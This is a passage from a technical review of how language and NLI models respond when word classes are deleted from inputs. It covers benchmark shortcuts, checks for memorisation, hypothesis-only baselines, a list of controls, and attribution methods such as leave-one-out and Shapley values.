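| Determiners | 92% / 93% | 92% / 91% | 93% / 93% |
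| Numerals | 97% / 68% | 98% / 71% | 97% / 65% |
| Pronouns | 97% / 99% | 97% / 97% | 97% / 92% |
| Conjunctions | 99% / 100% | 99% / 98% | 99% / 94% |
| Everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 76% / 42% | 77% / 26% | 76% / 24% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 34% / 17% | 38% / 8% | 33% / 13% |

The order of the word classes on MNLI is almost the same as for BERT in 2021, although nobody fine-tuned these models on MNLI. Adverbs are the only class whose removal clearly hurts performance more on MNLI than on ANLI, possibly because they include "not" and "never", which are strong cues for contradiction in MNLI. Removing numerals has little effect on MNLI but lowers above-chance performance by about a third on ANLI, where hypotheses often depend on a date or a quantity.

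On ANLI, Qwen3.8-27B's *R* stays at or above 93% when only determiners, only pronouns or only conjunctions are removed. It drops to 42% when all three are removed together with numerals and prepositions (second-to-last row). Numerals account for much of that drop. Prepositions may also contribute, but no ablation removes them alone.

Function words can also matter outside natural language inference. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words from school maths problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.4%. With only nouns, verbs and numbers left, it fell to 22.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the response limit also fell as the prompts got shorter, from 400 tokens to 300 and then 200.

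Model size made little difference to the robustness of OLMo 3, whose two versions have about 7 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. The larger one is about 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI pairs. Without nouns, it kept 70% of its advantage over guessing on MNLI, against 68% for the smaller model, and 19% on ANLI, against 14%. The ANLI figures correspond to accuracies only about 6 and 3 points above guessing. Models of similar size differed much more, with Muse Glimmer 30B keeping just 47% on MNLI.

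**Examples in the prompt.** Fine-tuning on noun-free pairs had helped BERT and RoBERTa cope with noun-free tests, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried the equivalent for prompted models. They put five labelled examples in the prompt, either intact or without nouns, and tested both OLMo models. On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B kept 72% with either kind of example, and the 7B model kept 67%. On the first round of ANLI, five examples raised the larger model's *R* from 23% to 31%, again whether or not the examples had nouns. The models benefited from seeing examples of the task but did not adapt to the missing words. Fine-tuning used hundreds of thousands of examples, so a prompt with more than five might still have an effect.

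Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI when nouns were removed. Every other system retained at least 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. Without verbs, Grok retained more on ANLI (68%) than on MNLI (60%).

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because the result comes from one model, tested on the first 400 items of each task and scored on raw accuracy. Sampling error alone is about ±5 points of accuracy at that size, or around ±13 points of *R* on MNLI. A drift toward one label may also distort the raw scores. Centring more than doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MNLI, and a similar correction for Grok could widen the gap between the two datasets again. Grok's 38% on ANLI is still well above the next best figure, 29%, so reasoning models are worth testing on a larger scale.

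### What class averages say about single words

Nouns are the most common class, so removing them deletes the most words. These tables alone therefore don't show which words matter most. The next table divides BERT's loss on MNLI by the number of words removed from the test set. That set has roughly 9,800 pairs, so 10,000 words is about one per pair.

| Class | Words removed | Accuracy lost | Points lost per 10,000 words |
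|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 17,639 | 11.3 points | 6.4 |
| Numerals | 4,233 | 2.0 points | 4.8 |
| Adjectives | 23,724 | 9.1 points | 3.8 |
| Nouns | 81,882 | 13.9 points | 1.7 |
| Verbs | 57,914 | 9.8 points | 1.7 |
| Determiners | 32,921 | 4.4 points | 1.3 |
| Conjunctions | 9,458 | 1.0 points | 1.0 |
| Pronouns | 20,526 | 1.8 points | 0.9 |

Nouns drop from first place to fourth, level with verbs, and numerals rise from sixth to second. Frequency doesn't explain everything, since determiners are nearly twice as common as adverbs, but removing them hurts performance less than half as much. *MERGE*, which replaced words instead of deleting them, compared word classes within the same NLI problems to avoid this imbalance in frequency. The best model generally handled replaced nouns better than replaced verbs, and replaced adjectives best, although the order varied somewhat between datasets.

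Removing a rare word class also looks harmless because many pairs don't contain it. MNLI's test set has 4,233 numerals, so at least 57% of its pairs have none, and the ablation leaves those pairs unchanged. An *R* of 97% without numerals is therefore weak evidence of how the ablation affects pairs that do contain them. Numerals are more common in the first round of ANLI, which has about 3.5 per pair.

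Even the loss per word does not estimate the effect of a single deletion. For nouns, the loss is about 1.7 points per noun removed from a pair, whereas Pham and colleagues' BERT lost 4.9 points on e-SNLI when a single token was missing. The datasets differ, and each word matters more in e-SNLI's shorter sentences. But there is also no reason to expect the eighth missing noun to do as much damage as the first, particularly if earlier deletions have already removed the words the model needed.

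Removing words together can also do more damage than removing each one separately, because the remaining words may help a model guess a single missing word. A model might therefore cope with losing one noun but not all of them. In their 2022 study, Talman and colleagues hid one noun in each MRPC sentence and had RoBERTa predict it. RoBERTa was correct 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%.

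An average over a word class also combines words with very different roles. In "The man has no glasses", "The" and "no" are both determiners, but deleting "The" barely changes the meaning, while deleting "no" reverses it. "The" is far more common than "no", so a 92% retained share when determiners are removed mostly reflects deletions that shouldn't matter.

Conjunctions have the highest retained share of any word class, yet deleting a single "and" can change what a language model writes. In an example from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, a model was answering a factual question, and its most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered that to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most likely. The two words were close in probability, and the change came in the middle of a text, so it may not have affected the final answer.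 Deleting a conjunction could just as easily change an NLI model's label when the model is nearly undecided between two labels, and a class average would not show which sentence pairs are affected.

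## What unchanged answers show about shortcuts

If a tester deletes the word that made a hypothesis false and the model still predicts contradiction, the model may be using a shortcut. Its answer did not depend on the deleted evidence, and SNLI and MNLI contain plenty of cues that could have produced the same answer. However, a model can also keep its answer for several other reasons.

In the SNLI pair about the man who inspects a uniform, the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." A model that still predicts contradiction after "inspects" is deleted may be using "sleeping" as a cue. It may instead have inferred that the man is awake, since most verbs that fit before "the uniform" describe someone who is. SNLI has been public since 2015, so a large language model may have memorised the pair and its label. The model may also predict contradiction for any input that looks odd. In other pairs,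 the prediction may stay the same because the rest of the premise repeats the evidence in the deleted word, or because the hypothesis states a fact that the model learned in training.

A single surviving answer fits all of these explanations, but they differ in what should happen on other inputs:

| Why the answer survived | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | The answer survives without the premise, but not without the cue. |
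| Redundant word | People who see only the shortened pair choose the same label. |
| Filled gap | Answers survive more often when the missing word is easy to guess. |
| Prior knowledge | The answer survives without the premise, but not when invented names replace the real ones. |
| Memorised item | Answers survive more often on items in the training data than on similar new ones. |
| Default label | Most surviving answers have the same label, and other answers change to it. |

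Removing the premise is not enough to identify a shortcut, because prior knowledge and memorisation can also produce the right answer without it.

### Redundant and guessable words

Only human readers can show whether a deleted word was redundant. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had volunteers label only the intact pairs, so redundant words may explain part of the robustness they measured.

Gap-filling is harder to isolate. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then blanked out or replaced some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right next number. One model was right about half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences raised that limit to 90%.

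To see where the recovery happened, Garg and Beck copied activations from a run on the intact sequence into a run on the damaged one. In the first layer, copying them at a damaged position affected the output about 20 times as much as copying them at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, so the effects of the damage and its repair had spread through the sequence. Five pretrained language models showed a similar shift on question-answering tasks. Garg and Beck warn that prior knowledge may help those models recover, and that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the model reached it the same way.

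Many deleted words are also redundant because people can work them out from the remaining words, as they can the missing number in 2, 4, _, 8. If people would fill the gap with the same word as the model, their label for the shortened pair already reflects that word. Gap-filling is a separate explanation for an unchanged answer only when the model guesses a word that people could not, or relies on a guess where people would choose neutral.

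Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess a hidden content word in each pair. It guessed the exact word in 56.3% of MNLI pairs, but in only 29.0% when the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the pair. Many of the correct guesses therefore came from copying the word from the other sentence. A single deletion often leaves a copy of the word to fill the gap with, but removing every noun from both sentences leaves none, so gap-filling probably affects single-word tests more than word-class ablations.

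It is also hard to predict which words a model can restore. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), researchers removed whole words from texts and had a language model reconstruct the texts. Choosing the words by length worked best when they removed little text, and choosing them by frequency worked best when they removed the most.

### Looking for memorised items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether memorisation could explain why models keep much more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI when the nouns are missing. The simplest argument against it is that their fine-tuned RoBERTa keeps 72% on MNLI, more than any prompted model. It learned from MNLI's training pairs, not the evaluation pairs, so a model can be this robust without memorising the test.

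The word-guessing test also helped check whether the language models had seen the benchmarks. If Qwen3.8-27B had memorised MNLI, it should have been unusually good at restoring MNLI's words, but it restored slightly more in the first two rounds of ANLI (34.0% and 31.3%) than on MNLI. Another check used Min-K%++, a statistical measure based on the least likely tokens in a text. A model tends to assign these tokens higher probability if it has seen the text before. For OLMo 3 32B, this measure also suggested more familiarity with the first two rounds of ANLI than with MNLI.

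The most direct check was a search of OLMo's public training data for exact 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. It found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. ANLI takes many of its passages from Wikipedia, which explains the difference. The search found only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset. OLMo was trained on much of ANLI's source text, but there is little sign that it was trained on the benchmark items themselves.

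If exposure made a model robust, items whose premise appears in the training data would lose less accuracy after an ablation than other items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared the two groups in 80 combinations of four models, four test sets (MNLI and the three ANLI rounds) and five perturbations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 7 of them. Those seven differences went in both directions, and the average difference over all 80 was less than one point. About four of the 80 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if exposure had no effect, so seven is weak evidence of one.

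However, a model could recall the answer only if it had seen the premise, hypothesis and label together, not just the premise on Wikipedia. The search found too few hypotheses (10–18 per task) to test this. It also covered only the training data of OLMo 2, the previous version, and would have missed reformatted copies of a benchmark. These checks show that familiarity with the source text doesn't make a model robust, but they are much weaker evidence about memorised labels.

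### Easy and hard items

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier on words and two-word sequences. They called an item "easy" if the classifier labelled it correctly and "hard" if it didn't, as Gururangan and colleagues had done in 2018. If a model relies on cues in the hypothesis and the perturbation leaves those cues in place, its accuracy should fall less on easy items than on hard ones.

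That is what happened on MNLI with the three most robust language models, OLMo 3 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the difference between the losses on hard and easy items for the two OLMo models:

| Perturbation | OLMo 3 32B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 7.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Words shuffled | 10.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Premise removed | 18.1 points | 17.0 points |

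Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference of 2.0 points when the nouns were missing. The pattern reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no", "never" and the other function words. In that condition, the three models lost 2.3–4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis call the comparison conservative because models start with higher accuracy on easy items, so their accuracy there has further to fall. The models in the table do start higher on easy items, but this makes the reversal less impressive. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on intact easy items and 87.4% on intact hard ones. If accuracy on both groups fell to the same level, it would fall 6.2 points more on the easy items, whatever the reason for the fall.

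OLMo 3 32B's advantage on the easy items grows from 6.2 points to 13.7 without nouns and 24.3 without the premise, then shrinks to between 2 and 4 points when only nouns and verbs remain. The advantage therefore mostly disappears when the function words are removed, as expected if those words carried the cues. But this perturbation also removes adjectives and adverbs, so we can't conclude that negation alone is responsible.

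The results for the other five models are much less consistent:

- Muse Glimmer 30B lost less on easy items only when the verbs were missing or the words were shuffled.
- GPT-4o showed the opposite effect without nouns, losing 9.2 points more on easy items, and no reliable difference under the other perturbations.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 7.9 points less on easy items without the premise, but showed no reliable difference otherwise.
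- Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference.

The last four are the hosted models. The researchers tested these on at most 2,000 MNLI items, so the tests may have missed small effects. A small sample doesn't explain why GPT-4o's result went the other way. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the hosted models may use cues that the classifier can't detect, such as word overlap, and they can't rule out memorisation for these models. The evidence for hypothesis shortcuts on MNLI itself therefore comes mainly from three models with public weights.

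### New items in two styles

The strongest test uses 368 items that none of the models could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the premises from Wikipedia articles created after 1 September 2026 and Wikipedia's daily news pages after that date. They dropped any sentence that shared a 13-word sequence with the OLMo training data. For each premise, two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, then wrote one hypothesis per label in each of two styles.

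The prompt for the *MNLI-style* items contained MNLI's instructions to annotators and examples from its training set. The prompt for the *cue-free* items prohibited the best-known cues, including negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the results without knowing the intended labels. The researchers kept an item only if all its labels matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem, which left 168 MNLI-style items and 148 cue-free ones. The other 52 items pair sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles.

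The two styles did differ in their cues. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

If memorisation made models robust on MNLI, they should be fragile on both kinds of new item. If cues made them robust, they should keep more on the MNLI-style items. The table gives *R*, the share of above-chance performance that remains:

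| Model | No nouns, MNLI-style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI-style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
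| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | Not tested | Not tested |

Without nouns, all eight models kept more on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. Within the MNLI-style set, removing the nouns led to losses that were 11–28 points smaller on easy items than on hard ones. The interval for this difference excluded zero for seven of the eight models, including all four hosted models, which had shown no such effect on MNLI without nouns.

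Memorisation can't explain results on items that did not exist when the models were trained, and the known cues explain only part of the robustness. Averaged over the eight models, *R* without nouns is about 61% on MNLI-style items and 48% on items without the best-known cues, a drop of about 13 points. The robustness that remains may come from evidence in the undeleted words, word overlap between the two sentences, or cues that a classifier trained on MNLI can't recognise.

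The cues may be stronger than MNLI's because language models wrote the hypotheses. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak gave three earlier models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the resulting data scored 86–96%, and a simple classifier needed only ten words to pass 60% for each of the three models. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses. The MNLI-style items have a milder version of this problem, since the classifier that scored 65.5% on them scored 54.3% on MNLI. This difference may be why the hosted models responded to cues in the new items but not in MNLI.

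The two sets also differ in other ways. For example, the cue-free hypotheses are longer, and length can affect how much survives an ablation. Most items have a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. With so few items, the sampling error on each *R* is roughly ±11 points, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 53% and 49% are indistinguishable. The agreement among eight models is more convincing, but they all answered the same items, so an oddity in those items could affect every model.

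### When the model already knows the answer

BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence, shows that answers can stay the same after words are deleted even when the hypotheses contain no cues to the label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used its 1,519 yes/no questions. They treated each question as the hypothesis and its passages as the premise, and perturbed only the passages. A classifier given only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, below the 64.9% for always answering yes.

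They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. These are the ranges of *R*, calculated from AUC, for the five language models they ran on both datasets:

| What the researchers removed | MNLI | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 55–79% | 88–98% |
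| Everything except nouns and verbs | 38–47% | 83–96% |
| The whole premise or passage | 26–51% | 64–89% |

GPT-4o kept 89% of its performance on BioASQ without any passage, most likely because it had already learned the biology. The models probably hadn't memorised the questions. Some questions are newer than several models' training data, and on questions that ask for a specific fact, those models kept about the same share of their performance without passages whether the questions were new or old. The evidence that the models used biomedical knowledge still comes from ruling out other explanations, and a stronger question-only classifier might find cues that the simple one missed.

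Knowledge doesn't explain everything in the table either, because the shortened passages were still informative. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much the passages contributed to each model's performance by subtracting what the model achieved from the question alone. When only nouns and verbs were left, the passages kept 51–73% of their contribution for four of the five models, compared with at most 25% for premises on MNLI. For GPT-4o the figure was 23%, but the interval ran from −14% to 50% because the full passages had added only five points.

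The BioASQ results also show how a model that defaults to one label can look robust. As the researchers removed more evidence, most models increasingly answered yes. Their accuracy on questions whose answer is yes stayed at 97–100% under every perturbation, and nearly all the errors were on questions whose answer is no. Judged only on the yes questions, deletion would seem to have almost no effect. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception and lost accuracy on both kinds of question.

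McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest controls for prior knowledge in NLI itself, in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They used pairs in which both sentences name the same two things, such as the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas". The new premise almost never entails the hypothesis, so a model that still answers "entailment" is usually wrong.

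Each model was also asked separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. When a model had labelled a hypothesis true, it was about twice as likely to answer wrongly that a random premise entailed that hypothesis (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

McKenna and colleagues also swapped the names in both sentences for others of the same type, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones, so its original answers depended partly on memorised information about the people and places. All three models are now obsolete, and a current one may do better, but the name swap would test it just as well.

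Factual knowledge is unlikely to help much on SNLI, whose captions describe unnamed people. It could help on ANLI, and there is some sign of this in the 2026 results. GPT-4o keeps 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI without the premise, but only 26% when given both sentences without their nouns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and both OLMo models show the same pattern. A complete hypothesis still contains its names, which may be enough for a model to recall the relevant fact. Cues in the hypothesis could also explain the pattern, since removing the premise lowered most models' scores by 8–14 points less on easy items than on hard ones in ANLI's later rounds.

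### What hypothesis-only tests can establish

Much of the case for shortcuts comes from classifiers that never see the premise. When such a classifier does badly, researchers often conclude that a dataset is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* shows why this doesn't follow, using a modified SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Together they reveal the label:

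| Word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word alone gives any information about the label. A model given both sentences can memorise the nine combinations of code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

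The paper then looks for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain is equivalent to solving 15% of the "hard" items, the 29.9% that the classifier got wrong with only the hypothesis.

In one of those items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The classifier correctly predicted contradiction. The most similar training pairs also had hypotheses about a crying child and premises that ended in "camera", because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras. The paper treats this extra word as useless to a person, which seems right for "camera". In another item, the premise ends in "toy train" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys." The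 word "train" is at least weak evidence of a toy, so the 15% may include some reasonable inferences.

Researchers still defend new datasets by showing that classifiers do poorly when given only the hypothesis. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that classifiers do much worse without the premise, and concludes that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts and that understanding both sentences is critical. The result supports the first conclusion, at least for the classifiers tested, but not the second, because a classifier that relied on a pattern spanning both sentences, such as word overlap, would also do worse without the premise.

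*Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such a pattern in SNLI's hard items. A baseline that compares only the wording of the two sentences scored 44.6% on hard items and 39.1% on easy ones. Word overlap may therefore be more informative in items without obvious cues in the hypothesis, and a model that does well on them may be using a different shortcut.

A successful hypothesis-only test shows that a model could ignore the premise, but not that models given the premise do so. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) compared cue words in SNLI with the predictions of InferSent, a model that reads both sentences. Every hypothesis containing "Nobody" was a contradiction, but they report that InferSent predicted contradiction for only 42% of them. Of the hypotheses containing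 "sleeping", 88% were contradictions, and InferSent predicted contradiction for 24%. These prediction rates seem too low, because the model would then be wrong on most of these hypotheses despite an overall accuracy of 84%. Still, the comparison illustrates why it is useful to measure a cue's effect on the model as well as its frequency in the data.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, since these are the most likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, without changing the hypothesis. For example, they changed a premise about a girl walking an ox through a lush green field to one about a girl riding an ox across the Sahara.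 This changed the correct label for the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert from contradiction to entailment.

A model that follows cues in the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. This is how often a RoBERTa trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, with both sentences, gave the new correct label:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
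|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Each figure comes from 50 pairs, and the average is about 73%. A word-based classifier given both sentences scored only 16%, so the new premises did not simply contain obvious cues of their own. Srikanth and Rudinger ran a similar test on another 300 items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored 75–76%. They conclude that models trained on data full of artifacts still learn to use the premise.

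The exception is the 42% for neutral pairs that became entailments. A neutral hypothesis often contains a detail that its original premise did not support, and RoBERTa seems less likely to predict entailment for such a hypothesis even when the new premise does support the detail. The edited pairs may also have been unusually easy to classify. After training on a similar amount of SNLI, BERT scored only 54.3% on the revised premises that Kaushik and colleagues collected from crowd workers. BERT is an older model, but those workers were also told to change as little as possible, whereas the edits here include large changes such as replacing a green field with the Sahara.

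These results are compatible with under-sensitivity to deletion. Srikanth and Rudinger's edits give the model new evidence for a different answer, whereas a deletion only removes evidence. A model may use the premise when it is informative and rely on cues when it isn't.

Ignatev and colleagues tested the second situation by replacing every premise with "Something is happening." Nearly every hypothesis then becomes neutral, so a model that always answered neutral would match about a third of the original labels. With the real premises, their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 98.9% on easy items and 83.1% on hard ones. With the replacement premise, it matched the original label on 51.4% of easy items and 28.1% of hard ones. The fall on easy items shows that the model had been using the premises. The remaining 23-point gap between easy and hard items suggests that it relied on cues when the premise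 was uninformative.

### Which control to run for each explanation

It makes sense to start with the controls that remove the largest number of unchanged answers not caused by shortcuts, and to apply the other controls only to the answers that remain.

1. **Redundant word.** Ask several people to label the shortened pairs without seeing the originals. If they still choose the original label, the model's unchanged answer is correct and is not evidence of a shortcut. Keep only the pairs for which people choose a different label.

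2. **Default label.** Count the model's answers by label before and after the deletion. A default is likely if one label becomes much more common and most of the surviving answers have that label. Recalculate the predictions with centred scores where possible. An answer that no longer survives after centring probably depended on the default. Human labels are essential here, because a move toward neutral can be correct.

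3. **Prior knowledge.** Ask the model whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the premise. Then replace the names in both sentences with invented or rare ones of the same type and repeat the deletion. Knowledge is the likely explanation if the answer survives with the real names but not with the new ones. The model should also label the intact pair correctly with the new names, or the names themselves may be causing the trouble.

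4. **Memorised item.** Write new pairs in the style of the benchmark, using text published after the model's training data ends, and delete the same kinds of words. Memorisation predicts that answers will survive less often on the new pairs. Equal survival counts against it, but only if the cues are equally strong in both sets. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the benchmark should therefore score about the same on each.

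5. **Filled gap.** Ask the model to guess the deleted word from the rest of the pair. Gap-filling is plausible if answers survive mostly where the guess is right or means the same thing. If they survive just as often where the guess is wrong and would imply another label, the model is probably not relying on a reconstruction. The comparison should separate words that also appear in the other sentence, since the model can copy those.

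6. **Shortcut.** Delete or replace the suspected cue in the hypothesis without changing the correct label, for example by rewording "Nobody is standing" as "Everyone is sitting". If the answer changes, the model depended on the cue. Then restore the cue and rewrite the premise so that the correct label changes. A model that keeps its old answer is letting the cue override the evidence. If it follows the new premise but still keeps its answer after a deletion, it uses the cue only as a fallback.

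## Using deletion to explain a prediction

Deleting a suspected cue is useful only if the tester suspects the right word. To find candidates, the tester can delete each word in turn and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. That drop is the word's score. The words with the highest scores are the candidates, and the scores together are an explanation of that one prediction.

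### Leave-one-out

The simplest such method is leave-one-out. Feng and colleagues define it as follows, where *x* is the input, *y* is the label the model predicts for it, and *x*₋ᵢ is the input without word *i*:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here *f* is the model's probability for the label, so a tester who has recorded the fall in probability for each deletion already has these scores. Computing them takes *n* + 1 runs of the model for a pair with *n* words. For a prompted language model, *f* can be the probability of the answer word, rescaled so that the probabilities of the three labels add up to one.

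Take the premise "A young man is waiting outside" and the hypothesis "The man is waiting indoors." Suppose that two models both predict contradiction with a probability of 0.94. One compares the two sentences. The other has learned a cue, that "indoors" usually goes with contradiction. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Sentence | Word deleted | Comparing model: probability | Comparing model: score | Cue model: probability | Cue model: score |
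|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | A | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Premise | young | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Premise | man | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Premise | is | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Premise | waiting | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Premise | outside | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Hypothesis | The | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis | man | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
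| Hypothesis | is | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis | waiting | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Hypothesis | indoors | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

The hypothesis scores hardly distinguish the models, since "indoors" has the highest score in both. The premise scores differ because deleting "outside" leaves a neutral pair, but only the comparing model's output changes. In a contradiction like this one, a high score in the hypothesis without a comparably high score in the premise suggests a shortcut.

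The comparing model's scores add up to 1.82, almost twice the probability they are supposed to explain, so they are not shares of the prediction. The total is this high because the contradiction depends on both "outside" and "indoors", and each word gets nearly full credit for it.

The gradient estimate that Feng and colleagues used for input reduction avoids a separate run for each word. If eᵢ is the vector that represents word *i*, then setting that vector to zero lowers the output by roughly

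eᵢ · ∂f(y | x) / ∂eᵢ

This method extends the slope at the intact pair in a straight line. It worked well for Feng and colleagues' models but can fail badly elsewhere. In the conventional transformer that Tongloy and colleagues trained on e-SNLI, deleting the word the method ranked first changed the answer in 14% of pairs, compared with 55% for leave-one-out. Deleting the five words it ranked last changed the answer in 29% of pairs, more often than deleting five random words (19–20%). A likely reason is that a confident model's output can be almost flat near the intact pair and fall steeply only further away, so the slope at the intact pair does not predict the fall.

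### Representation erasure

Feng and colleagues credit leave-one-out to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). Li and colleagues erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units and whole words, and measured how each erasure affected the model. They tested this on tagging and sentiment tasks, not on NLI.

Their score differs from the one above. Let *S* be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the *correct* label, so that a larger *S* means a worse prediction. The importance of a word is the relative increase in *S* when the word is missing, averaged over the examples that contain it:

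importance = average of (S without the word − S) / S

The paper's formula subtracts the two terms in the opposite order. Scores calculated that way could never exceed 1, but the paper reports a score of 104 for "masterpiece" in film reviews.

Dividing by *S* inflates the scores of words in examples where the model was already confident. A deletion that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60 scores about 50, while one that lowers it by the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.21, scores about 2. The plain difference in probability is easier to interpret.

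Using the correct label helps when the model is wrong, because a negative score then identifies a word that contributed to the error. For example, erasing "revelatory" from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams." cut *S* by 90%. Feng and colleagues' version uses the predicted label, so it works on pairs whose correct label is unknown.

Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Checking every combination takes too long, so they trained a second model to choose the words. They gave it a reward of 1/*k* if removing *k* words changed the label, and no reward otherwise.

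Erasure measures what a particular trained model uses, which may not be something the task requires. In one of their experiments, a single dimension of one set of word vectors dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the model, another dimension became dominant, and removing that one too did not reduce performance.

### When either of two words is enough

The hypothesis could instead be "The old man is waiting indoors." The premise still has a young man waiting outside, so the hypothesis is wrong about both his age and his location. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that a model gives contradiction a probability of 1 if the hypothesis contains "old", "indoors" or both, and 0 if it contains neither.

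| Hypothesis | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|
| The old man is waiting indoors. | 1 |
| The old man is waiting. | 1 |
| The man is waiting indoors. | 1 |
| The man is waiting. | 0 |

These answers are correct, but the leave-one-out scores of "old" and "indoors" are both 1 − 1 = 0. The scores imply that neither word matters, although deleting both reverses the answer. The main weakness of leave-one-out is that it measures the effect of deleting a word only while all the others are present, so it misses a word's contribution when another word is enough to produce the same answer.

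Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by also considering what a word adds when other words are absent. Start with neither of the two words and put them back one at a time. The first one to return raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing:

| Order of return | "old" adds | "indoors" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "old", then "indoors" | 1 | 0 |
| "indoors", then "old" | 0 | 1 |
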